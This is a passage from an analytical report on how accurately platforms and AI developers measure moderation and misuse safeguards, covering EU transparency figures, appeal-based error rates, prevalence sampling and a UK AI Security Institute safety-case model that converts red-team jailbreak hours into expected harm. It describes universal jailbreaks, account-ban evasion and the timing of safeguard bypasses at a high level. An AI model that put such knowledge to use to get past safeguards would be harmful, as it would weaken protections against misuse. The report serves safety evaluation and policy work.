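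Successful attacks wrongly marked as failures are harder to correct, because nobody normally rereads the failures. In the public challenge, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Anthropic later calculated that rerunning the grader with fixes would have changed 0.26% of all verdicts. It also regraded the answers of two participants who had stopped at the last question, since a single wrong verdict could have hidden a fifth person who beat the system.

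## European Union accuracy reports on automated moderation

In the first half of 2025, Facebook's automatic systems removed about 19 million pieces of user content and closed 105 million accounts in the European Union, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). At that scale, a company learns of its mistakes mainly from user complaints and from samples that its staff recheck. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to publish how accurate such systems are. In the first reports to use a common format, from February 2026, eight social networks gave accuracy figures between 84% and 100%. The networks seem to have calculated these figures on very different sets of content, so the figures can't be used to rank the platforms.

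### What the law requires

Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA requires online services, except small firms, to publish indicators of the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months instead of once a year. Article 42(2)(c) also requires them to break the indicators down by each of the EU's 24 official languages.

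The Act does not define accuracy, and at first each platform chose its own measure. For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2%, while Meta reported how often it had reversed automatic decisions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (European Commission, 2024) introduced templates that platforms have had to use since 1 July 2025. The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025. A second round followed in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

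In the section on automation, a platform reports how many measures it took solely by automated means and how many without automation, along with the same two counts for users' notices of illegal content. It then enters accuracy, precision and recall, in total and for each language, with separate rows for each moderation system. If only the images in a post break the rules, the post doesn't count towards any language. In a second, free-text template, the platform describes how it calculated the three indicators and may add others, such as the false-positive rate.

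The instructions for these fields contain no formulas, minimum sample sizes or margins of error. They also define the indicators as accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", but recall cannot be calculated from removed content alone because it also depends on the violating content that the system missed. To report recall, a platform therefore has to choose a wider set of content, such as everything users posted, everything its staff reviewed or everything it eventually removed.

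### The figures published in 2026

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the eight networks' figures. If a platform's accuracy A, precision p and recall r all describe the same items, a reader can work out what share b of those items broke the rules. The errors consist of missed violations, b(1 − r), and harmless items wrongly flagged, br(1 − p)/p. Together they make up 1 − A, which gives:

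b = (1 − A) / (1 − 2r + r/p)

The last column of the table applies this formula, allowing for rounding.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
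| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |

A system that removed nothing would match YouTube's accuracy of 98.9%, because about 98.9% of the items were harmless. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is also hard to interpret. YouTube reported about 30 million moderation actions on its own initiative in those six months. If 10 million of them were correct automatic removals, that recall would mean users had posted nearly 7 billion violating items, so YouTube probably calculated recall in some other way. Facebook's accuracy, which was rounded to 100%, is compatible with missing almost half of the violating content.

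TikTok's figures imply a set made up almost entirely of violating content. *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, an article about the same report in the trade publication Mobile Marketing Reads, suggests why. Automated systems took action on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. These percentages match the recall and precision in the table. TikTok's "recall" therefore seems to mean that, of the violating content TikTok found, software rather than people handled 93.8%. The calculation would exclude violating content that nobody found.

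The drop from 99.2% to 91.8% also isn't evidence that TikTok's moderation got worse. The older figure may have measured something else, and the newer report covers far more material, including comments for the first time.

Snapchat reported 84% accuracy, but this figure can't describe the same decisions as its two error rates. Snapchat missed 5% of violating items, so misses were at most 5% of all items. Of the items it flagged, 6% were flagged wrongly, so these were at most 6% of all items. The two kinds of error therefore add up to at most 11% of all items, and accuracy must be at least 89%. Averaging several classifiers wouldn't explain the gap if Snapchat weighted them in the same way for all three figures. It must have used different data, weights or definitions for at least one of them.

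### Differences between languages

Only some platforms followed the rule on languages. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Country figures are a poor substitute because they can combine several languages. A figure for Belgium, for example, mixes Dutch, French and German, and a detector that fails in one may do well in the others.

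Meta's report for the first half of 2025, the last before the new template, shows how large the differences can be. It uses the *automation overturn rate*, the share of automatic actions from January to June that Meta had reversed by the end of July.

| Language of Facebook content | Overturn rate |
|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| German | 18.5% |
| French | 15.7% |
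| English | 10.7% |
| Polish | 9.7% |
| Irish | 6.3% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |
| Facebook and Instagram, all automatic actions | 4.1% |

The overall rate of 4.1% is lower than the rate for any of the 24 languages, so it cannot be their average. The language rates cover only ordinary users' content on Facebook, whereas the overall rate also covers Instagram and apparently includes closed accounts. Facebook automatically closed more than five times as many accounts as it removed pieces of content, and it restored fewer than 1% of those accounts after complaints. A reader who saw only the overall rate would greatly underestimate how often Meta restores an Italian user's post.

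These rates don't show that Meta's detectors work worse in Italian than in Slovenian. Italian speakers may complain more often, or reviewers who know Italian may be quicker to admit a mistake. Slovenian and Irish have some of the lowest rates, even though developers have less training data for small languages. Meta doesn't publish the number of actions per language, so readers can't tell how much of Maltese's high rate is noise from a small number of actions.

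### What successful appeals leave out

Meta calls the overturn rate a "directionally approximate indicator of accuracy" and warns that some errors are never reversed and some reversals don't correct errors. An error rate based on appeals has the additional problem that it depends on how many people appeal. If reviewers never restore content that broke the rules, then:

Reported error rate = true error rate × share of wrongly affected users who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

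Two hypothetical platforms each remove a million posts automatically, 10% of them by mistake. Platform A puts an appeal button in the removal notice, while Platform B makes users find a form and explain their case in writing.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed by mistake | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of those users who appeal | 40% | 5% |
| Share of those appeals that succeed | 80% | 80% |
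| Posts restored | 32,000 | 4,000 |
| Reported error rate | 3.2% | 0.4% |

Platform B appears eight times as accurate because it made appealing harder. If it added a button like Platform A's, its reported error rate would rise even though its detector hadn't changed, so a company that wanted a lower rate would have a reason not to add one.

Facebook's data contain a similar case. In the first half of 2025, it restored about 2.5% of the content it had removed for hateful conduct and about the same share of what it had removed under its cybersecurity rules. Users contested 21% of the hateful-conduct removals and won 12% of those complaints, but they contested only 2.6% of the cybersecurity removals and won 94% of those complaints. Some of these complaints concern earlier removals, and a single faulty block may explain many of the cybersecurity cases. Still, if the uncontested cybersecurity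 removals were wrong only a tenth as often as the contested ones, the overall error rate for cybersecurity removals would be nearly 12%.

Appeals against removals also can't measure how much harmful content a platform leaves up. Platforms collect some evidence of this when someone who reported a post disputes the decision to keep it. Facebook received 1.9 million such complaints about ordinary content in the same half-year and removed about 190,000 items as a result. These complaints don't count towards the overturn rate, and they cover only content that someone noticed, reported and then complained about again.

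Disputes that go to outside bodies are even less representative. The bodies that settle DSA disputes out of court overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of resolved cases, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Only the most determined users go that far, so 52% is not an estimate of how often platforms are wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, also accepts disputes about content left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), so its cases include both kinds of error.

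### Sampling what people see

*Prevalence sampling* is a more direct way to find misses. A company draws a random sample of all views on its platform, labels the content in each, and calculates the share of views that were of violating content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, or 7 to 8 views per 10,000.

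The prevalence sample includes violating content that no detector flagged and no user reported. Prevalence measures how often users see violating content rather than how many posts were missed, because a post with a million views is a million times as likely to be sampled as a post with one. It also differs from recall because it excludes content the company removed before anyone saw it.

Sampling works badly for rare categories. With a true prevalence of 0.075%, a simple random sample of 100,000 views would contain about 75 violating ones, with a standard error of:

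√(0.00075 × 0.99925 / 100,000) = 0.0087 percentage points

The 95% interval would run from about 0.058% to 0.092%. The company would have to label about 1.15 million views to narrow it to the width of Meta's published range, and almost 28 million in total to do the same for each of the 24 official languages.

Some of the most serious harms are far rarer. If one view in a million shows a certain kind of abuse, a sample of 100,000 views has a 90% chance of containing no example. By the rule of three, the company could then conclude only that the prevalence was below 30 in a million. It can improve on this by oversampling views that a classifier flags and correcting the estimate afterwards. But this helps least with content the classifier misses, which is what the sampling is meant to find.

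Measured prevalence also depends on the people or models that label the sample. On Instagram, the figure for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to changes in reviewers' training and workflow. Meta announced in the same post that it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence in its next reports. When the figure for nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% over the following six months, Meta credited language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. Meta may well be right, but a change in measurement could also have contributed, and the published ranges don't separate the two effects.

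The EU's free-text template requires a measure of exposure, such as the percentage of views that go to illegal or rule-breaking content. It also requires, where applicable, an estimate of how many views such content gets before the platform acts. Exposure is the indicator that best captures missed content, but it is one of the hardest to compare because platforms can describe these measures in prose and don't have to break them down by language.

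### Meta's estimate that one or two removals in ten were mistakes

In announcements on 7 January 2025, Meta admitted that it had been removing too much content. It had taken down millions of items a day in December 2024, less than 1% of what users produced, and estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Meta (2026) still cites these announcements in its reporting on disinformation in Europe.

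Both figures can be true because they have different denominators. If Meta removes 1% of content and a fifth of the removals are wrong, it wrongly removes 0.2% of all content. Any given post is then very unlikely to be removed by mistake, even though one in five removed posts broke no rule. The same base-rate effect limits the precision of OpenAI's biology monitor.

Meta said it would use automatic enforcement mainly for illegal content and severe violations, and would wait for a user's report before acting on less severe violations. It also said it would require more confidence before removing anything, which amounts to raising the threshold.

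Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), published in December 2025, gave the company's first worldwide precision figures, which were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, the averages were around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong had fallen from as much as 13% to about 8%. It is less certain how much either platform has improved since the January announcement, which gave only a rough range and no method.

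A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a "very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025, while its rate of mistakes otherwise stayed about the same. If false positives had doubled for three days, the quarter's total would have risen by only about 3%, even though twice as many users as usual would have lost content by mistake on those days.

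It is harder to tell whether better precision meant more missed content. Meta said prevalence stayed about the same in most areas and attributed several of the increases to labelling changes or real-world events. But *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish publication, cites a study by Digitalt Ansvar which found that Meta cut the amount of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. If prevalence held steady, much of the moderation Meta cut must have affected content that was harmless or that few people saw. However, Meta's prevalence figures are worldwide, so an increase confined to the EU might not show up in them.

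Meta's European and worldwide figures for late 2025 also differ. Its DSA reports give a precision of 96% on Facebook and 97% on Instagram, which would mean that 3% to 4% of removals were wrong, compared with roughly one in ten worldwide. Automatic removals in Europe may be more accurate than Meta's removals in general, or the company may have measured the two differently. The 4% error rate on Facebook is close to the old overturn rate of 4.1%, so the new precision figure may also be based on reversed decisions, but that is only a guess.

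### Is the duty worth having?

Platforms have objected that these measurements are difficult. When outside experts urged Facebook in 2019 to publish precision and recall, the company replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures. Snapchat says it generally doesn't track the language of content, and that some content has no language. These difficulties are real, especially for a service built on pictures, but they justify publishing a figure with an explanation more than withholding it.

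Max Davy, a former data scientist on Canva's trust and safety team, argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the DSA mostly requires counts of removals and appeals, which can't show whether moderation is any good. In late 2024, for example, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was making more mistakes, but doesn't show how many. Davy also points out that companies already use precision and recall internally.

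The law now requires more than Davy says, since the template has fields for both precision and recall. But the first results largely support Davy's underlying criticism, because the "recall" field is of little use if TikTok and YouTube report different quantities in it.

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) emphasises that readers can now compare volumes of moderation across platforms and check the reports against a public database of individual decisions. Trujillo and colleagues made that check and found large mismatches that they could not have found from either set of figures alone. YouTube reported about 30 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, excluding ads, but the database contained only 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automatic moderation but marked none of their decisions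 in the database as fully automated.

A contradiction between figures doesn't show which one is right. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long seen transparency reports as public relations, and considers the independent audits required by Article 37 of the DSA an important remedy. An auditor with access to a platform's data could relabel a sample of decisions and recalculate precision, which outsiders can't do from the published totals.

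The EU's reporting duty improves on voluntary reports mainly because it covers people whose experience barely affects a worldwide average. If 1 in 1,000 of Facebook's automatic removals were in Maltese, an error rate of 24.7% in that language would add only 0.025 percentage points to the overall rate. Meta would have little reason to publish that figure voluntarily, and its worldwide precision reports contain no equivalent figure. The law also requires platforms to keep each report public for five years, even if the results are embarrassing.

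The Commission could make the language figures much more useful by also requiring platforms to report how many decisions each figure is based on and how they selected those decisions. A rate of 24.7% could come from 20 reversals among 81 removals or from 2,000 among 8,100. The 95% confidence interval would extend about 9 percentage points either side in the first case and less than 1 point in the second.

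## The UK AI Security Institute's proposals: from detector scores to a risk estimate

Even with exact precision and recall figures for all 24 languages, a reader would not know how much harm a detector's misses do, or whether that harm is acceptable. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute made two proposals for answering these questions about AI models. One is a five-step process for judging whether a company's safeguards are good enough. The other, which Institute staff wrote with outside researchers, is a worked example of turning red-team results into an estimate of yearly harm.

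### Five steps for judging safeguards

The steps come from the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Under "State Safeguard Requirements", the developer writes down what the safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the threat actors it has in mind and stating any assumptions. The Institute suggests starting from the company's existing rules. For example, a rule against using the model to carry out malicious cyber attacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards make users unable to do so. A test can then show whether the system meets the requirement.

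Under "Establish a Safeguards Plan", the developer lists all the safeguards it relies on. System safeguards, such as misuse detectors, stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep threat actors from reaching the model. Maintenance safeguards, such as patching jailbreaks, keep the other two working.

"Document Evidence of Sufficiency" covers test evidence, which can include red-teaming of the whole system or of single parts, results on existing datasets, and automated attacks. Recall on a fixed test set would be one piece of this evidence. The Institute wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.

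Because new jailbreaks appear after release, the developer also has to "Establish a Plan for Regular Assessment". The last step is to "Decide Whether the Evidence and Assessment Plan are Sufficient", in which the developer writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. The Institute sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version, redacted if necessary.

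OpenAI's recall of 0.838 for its biology monitor would be part of the evidence. To judge whether it is high enough, readers also need a requirement that specifies whom the monitor has to stop and how reliably. The Institute doesn't set a pass mark, so a developer could follow all five steps and conclude that a recall of 60% is sufficient, though it would have to defend that conclusion in a document that others can criticise.

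### From red-team hours to expected damage

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. This definition comes from a UK Ministry of Defence standard quoted in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it is too weak to do serious harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that could do serious harm, so the argument has to rest on the model's safeguards.

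The Institute's hypothetical developer sets a limit on expected harm, measured for example in deaths or financial damage per year, and has to show that its AI assistant stays below that limit. The developer is worried about novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice makes an *attempt* by spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way.

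The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a misuse attempt would involve and keep it from the team that builds the safeguards. Red-teamers try to get answers, in any order and with any wording. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the same model would give without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer combines these curves into one and extends it beyond the hours tested.

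Account bans would constantly interrupt the red-teamers' work, so they keep their accounts. The developer tells them when it would have banned an account and adds time to their total. To set the amount, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try.

The timing of patches needs a similar correction. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could run through the whole list of requests at once, but a real attacker can use only a few answers a day before returning to other work, and the company may have patched the jailbreak by the next day. In the test, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests as well as every 24 hours.

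An *uplift model* then converts hours into harm:

Expected yearly damage = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Experts estimate p(t) for a world without the assistant and for a world with an unguarded assistant. (The published formula for the world without the assistant uses the unguarded curve, which looks like a misprint.) Safeguards stretch the unguarded curve:

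p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

A novice with the unguarded assistant makes Q requests per unit of time, so r requests take r/Q. With safeguards, the same requests take E(r) longer but lead to the same chance of success. E(r) comes from the red team. The added risk is the expected damage with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected damage with no assistant.

This model doesn't include recall. A detector reduces the estimated risk only by slowing attackers down, so one that catches 99% of attempts but has a known universal jailbreak reduces it only a little.

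### A worked example

Suppose 50 novices a year make an attempt, each working on it for two months at 150 hours a month. Each month of work raises a novice's chance of success by 0.02 percentage points without the assistant and by 0.2 percentage points with the unguarded assistant. Each success causes $1 billion of damage.

Each month of work with the unguarded assistant involves 100 requests. With the safeguards in place, the red team needs two hours to get each answer and would lose an account after every ten answers, which adds another ten hours. The average is therefore three hours per request, or 300 hours for 100 requests, so a month of work with the unguarded assistant would take three months with the safeguards.

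No assistant: 50 × 2 × 0.02% × $1 billion = $20 million a year

Unguarded assistant: 50 × 2 × 0.2% × $1 billion = $200 million

Safeguarded assistant: $200 million / 3 = $67 million

Added risk: $67 million − $20 million = $47 million

The next table changes one input at a time. All values are invented. The ranges are wider for inputs that experts would find harder to estimate or that could change suddenly.

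| Input | Assumed value | Range tried | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | 5 to 500 | $4.7 million to $467 million |
| Damage per success | $1 billion | $100 million to $10 billion | $4.7 million to $467 million |
| Hours to get past the safeguards, per request | 3 | 30 to 0.3 | $0 to $147 million |
| Monthly chance of success, unguarded assistant | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.4% | $13 million to $113 million |
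| Months spent on an attempt | 2 | 1 to 4 | $23 million to $93 million |

The number of attempts and the damage per success can each raise the estimate tenfold, and together they can raise it a hundredfold, to $4.7 billion. The red team's result can raise it much less. Even if the safeguards failed completely, the added damage would be $180 million, less than four times the original estimate.

The red team's result matters more at the lower end, because strong safeguards can reduce the added risk to zero. Once a request takes more than 13.5 hours, novices would do better without the assistant, and their number no longer matters. The formula then gives a negative number because it assumes they keep using the assistant, and a developer should count this as zero. The two guesses about attempts and damage therefore matter most for moderate safeguards, which slow attackers down but leave the assistant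 useful to them.

It also matters how the hours are distributed over requests. Suppose a novice can find a universal jailbreak in 30 hours and then use it freely. This takes a fifth of a month, which leaves 1.8 months of work with an effectively unguarded assistant:

50 × 1.8 × 0.2% × $1 billion − $20 million = $160 million

A developer could report "30 hours to a universal jailbreak" for this system and "3 hours per request" for the original one. This system adds more than three times as much risk, even though its figure sounds better. The developer therefore needs the whole curve, and patching matters because it forces attackers to spend time finding a jailbreak again.

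### Updating the estimate after release

The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit. For months after release, the red team keeps searching for jailbreaks, and may take them from social media or buy them on black markets, as real attackers could. If the estimate is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* calls this a continuous signal of risk and suggests that a bounty programme could supply it.

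In the worked example, the risk estimate is $47 million, so a company with a limit of $100 million could release the system. If the red team later found the 30-hour jailbreak, the estimate would rise to $160 million and the company would have to act, even if the detector's score on its original test set hadn't changed.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which people start attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all safeguards. The risk rises gradually because attempts take time to complete. In their illustration, the risk crosses the limit after three months, leaving a two-month margin.

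This margin exists only when the harm takes months to prepare. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale damage within days, a month would be far too long. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that developers probably couldn't respond in time to such threats and leave the problem open. This is a serious limitation for cyber offences, which may need only a few successful requests.

### How much to trust the result

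Nobody knows how many people attempt this kind of harm. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each part of one attack scenario, discussed their differences and estimated again. Their answers varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the size of the damage than for the other inputs.

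Even a careful risk estimate can depend heavily on the assumed severity of harm. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research centre GovAI, considers AI that adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza, and that also helps them plan attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths per year. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If such epidemics killed a tenth as many people, the estimate would be 1,200 additional deaths per year.

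Clymer and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn against relying on it where the conclusion is sensitive to its details. They still think an uncertain model is usually better than none. Their main remedy is to choose cautious input values, so that the true risk is probably below the estimate.

Caution also has a drawback, because pessimistic assumptions compound when multiplied together. Taking the most pessimistic value of all five inputs in the table gives added damage of $63 billion a year, over 1,300 times the central estimate. Few companies could release anything if they had to assume the worst for every input. Clymer and colleagues recognise that overly conservative evaluations would be "crying wolf", and leave it to future work to make evaluations reliable without so much caution.

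A more modest use of the model is to divide the expected damage with an assistant by the expected damage without one. The two worst guesses, the number of attempts and the damage per success, multiply both scenarios equally and so cancel. In the example, the ratio is 10 for the unguarded assistant and 3.3 for the safeguarded one. A company could report these ratios with more confidence than the $47 million figure, although they don't show whether the risk is acceptable. Experts can also estimate relative changes. In a pilot survey for GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, cybersecurity experts and forecasters considered a world in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite exploits. Their median estimates of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold.

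The red team may be weaker than the real attackers. In the example safety case, the developer hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for success, replaces those who do badly and gives none of them shares in the company. The contractors also get feedback on every answer, as participants in Anthropic's public challenge did. These are good precautions, and the red team is only being compared with novices, but a novice who downloads a jailbreak benefits from its inventor's skill. The developer relies on its red team finding the jailbreak at about the same time as attackers do, which may not happen if they share it privately.

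The uplift model doesn't cover skilled groups or states. The safety case includes a separate claim that the assistant can't raise risk above the limit except by helping novices in the one way considered. The only evidence given for that claim is an expert assessment of capability tests. Expert assessment is also the only evidence given for the claims that the harmful requests are representative and that the uplift model's inputs are cautious. The final figure alone doesn't show which parts came from measurement and which from opinion, so a company should publish the range for each input next to the result.

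The uplift model also has no term for false alarms. A company could lower its estimated risk by blocking every question about biology, as Anthropic nearly did with Fable 5 at launch, and the estimate would not reflect the legitimate questions blocked. The expected-cost formula for detector errors would have to account for those.

### What other instruments ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, mostly covers company procedures. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a sample safety framework that appears to follow the code's structure, with headings that include model reports, monitoring after release, reports of serious incidents and public transparency.

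Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, is similarly broad. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a second public draft. The first draft had seven objectives, including measuring misuse risk and responding to misuse after release. In *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the think tank IAPS recommended rearranging these objectives to follow a model's life from before training to the analysis of incidents.

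*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological abilities. Under it, a company should state how many items a test has, which model version it tested, which safeguards were active, how certain the results are, and whether anyone compared an automatic grader with human graders. The company should also say what result would have changed its conclusion. STREAM covers a model's abilities rather than its safeguards, but most of these points apply equally to detectors.

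GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* comes closest to a standard for detectors. It recommends reporting results for each type of biological risk and false-positive rates on benign prompts. It also recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering the model, since the same model may have different safeguards in an app and on another company's platform. The table compares these two proposals with the Institute's.

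| What a report would contain | Institute's five steps | Example safety case | GovAI's recommendations | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results by category | Not a separate step | One argument per route to harm | Yes, by type of biological risk | Results for each capability test |
| False positives on real traffic | Not a separate step | No | On benign prompts, not specifically real traffic | No |
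| Stated base rate | Threat actors and assumptions, but no rate | Expected attempts per year, not their share of traffic | Not among the recommendations | No |
| Costs | Not a separate step | Damage from misuse, but not from false alarms | Not among the recommendations | No |
| Adaptive testing | Red-teaming is one type of evidence | Yes, the central measurement | How easily people can bypass safeguards, and how the model performs when they do | Only the methods used to draw out the model's abilities |
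| Monitoring after release | Regular reassessment | Continuous red-teaming and a one-month deadline | Reassessment after new findings | No |

Even a company that followed all four proposals wouldn't have to publish how many harmless requests it blocks in real use, or the harm those errors cause. This gap is surprising because companies can measure false alarms on real traffic more easily than almost anything else in the table.

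Outside auditors could ask for these figures. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, they agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The statement also describes internal controls meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a different problem from misuse by people.

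Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published terms also don't require the auditors to measure a detector's recall or false-positive rate.

### Does publishing weak spots help attackers?

The main objection to fuller reports is that attackers can read them too. How much attackers would gain depends on how easily they could find the weakness on their own. Suppose a detector blocks 11 of 12 well-known attack families and misses the other completely. An attacker who tries them in random order needs 6.5 tries on average, so a report that names the missed family saves 5.5 tries. Publishing a new universal jailbreak that took an expert 30 hours to find would do far more damage, because any reader could then use it without the expertise or time needed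 to find it.

Much of what current reports omit would hardly help an attacker get past a detector, including false-positive rates, assumed base rates, the relative weights given to different errors and the number of test prompts. The objection that disclosure helps attackers applies mainly to recall by harm category and attack family, and to the attacks themselves. Companies already disclose some of this. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it published a list of the cyber harms that its classifiers are and are not designed to prevent.

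McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving an independent third party, such as a government institute, any details that are too sensitive to publish, and printing that party's statement in the report. This protects the details but requires readers to trust the reviewer. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as a warning about companies' safety evidence, and an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may not be independent enough.

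The rules of a confidential review can still be public. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition letter urging President Trump to release the government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Readers learn much more from a short statement if they know which tests the reviewer ran and what counted as a pass, even when the results stay secret.

Companies could also publish recall in coarse bands, such as above 95%, 80–95% and below 80%. Omni-moderation's recall of 38.0% on manipulation in BELLS-O would then appear as "below 80%". A deployer would know to test that category or add a second detector, and an attacker would learn little about how to exploit it. But its 68.0% recall on sexual content, a much smaller problem, would fall in the same band. GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" that combine several kinds of result. Such a level could hide a weak category,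 as an average does, unless the weakest result determines the level.

Delayed release suits weaknesses that a company can fix. Software companies have long asked researchers to report flaws privately first, and the Institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre support a similar approach for AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that 36% of 264 AI companies had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

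A delay also needs a fixed end date. Otherwise, a company could keep a weakness secret for as long as it remained unfixed, while the firms that build products on its models continued to rely on the detector.
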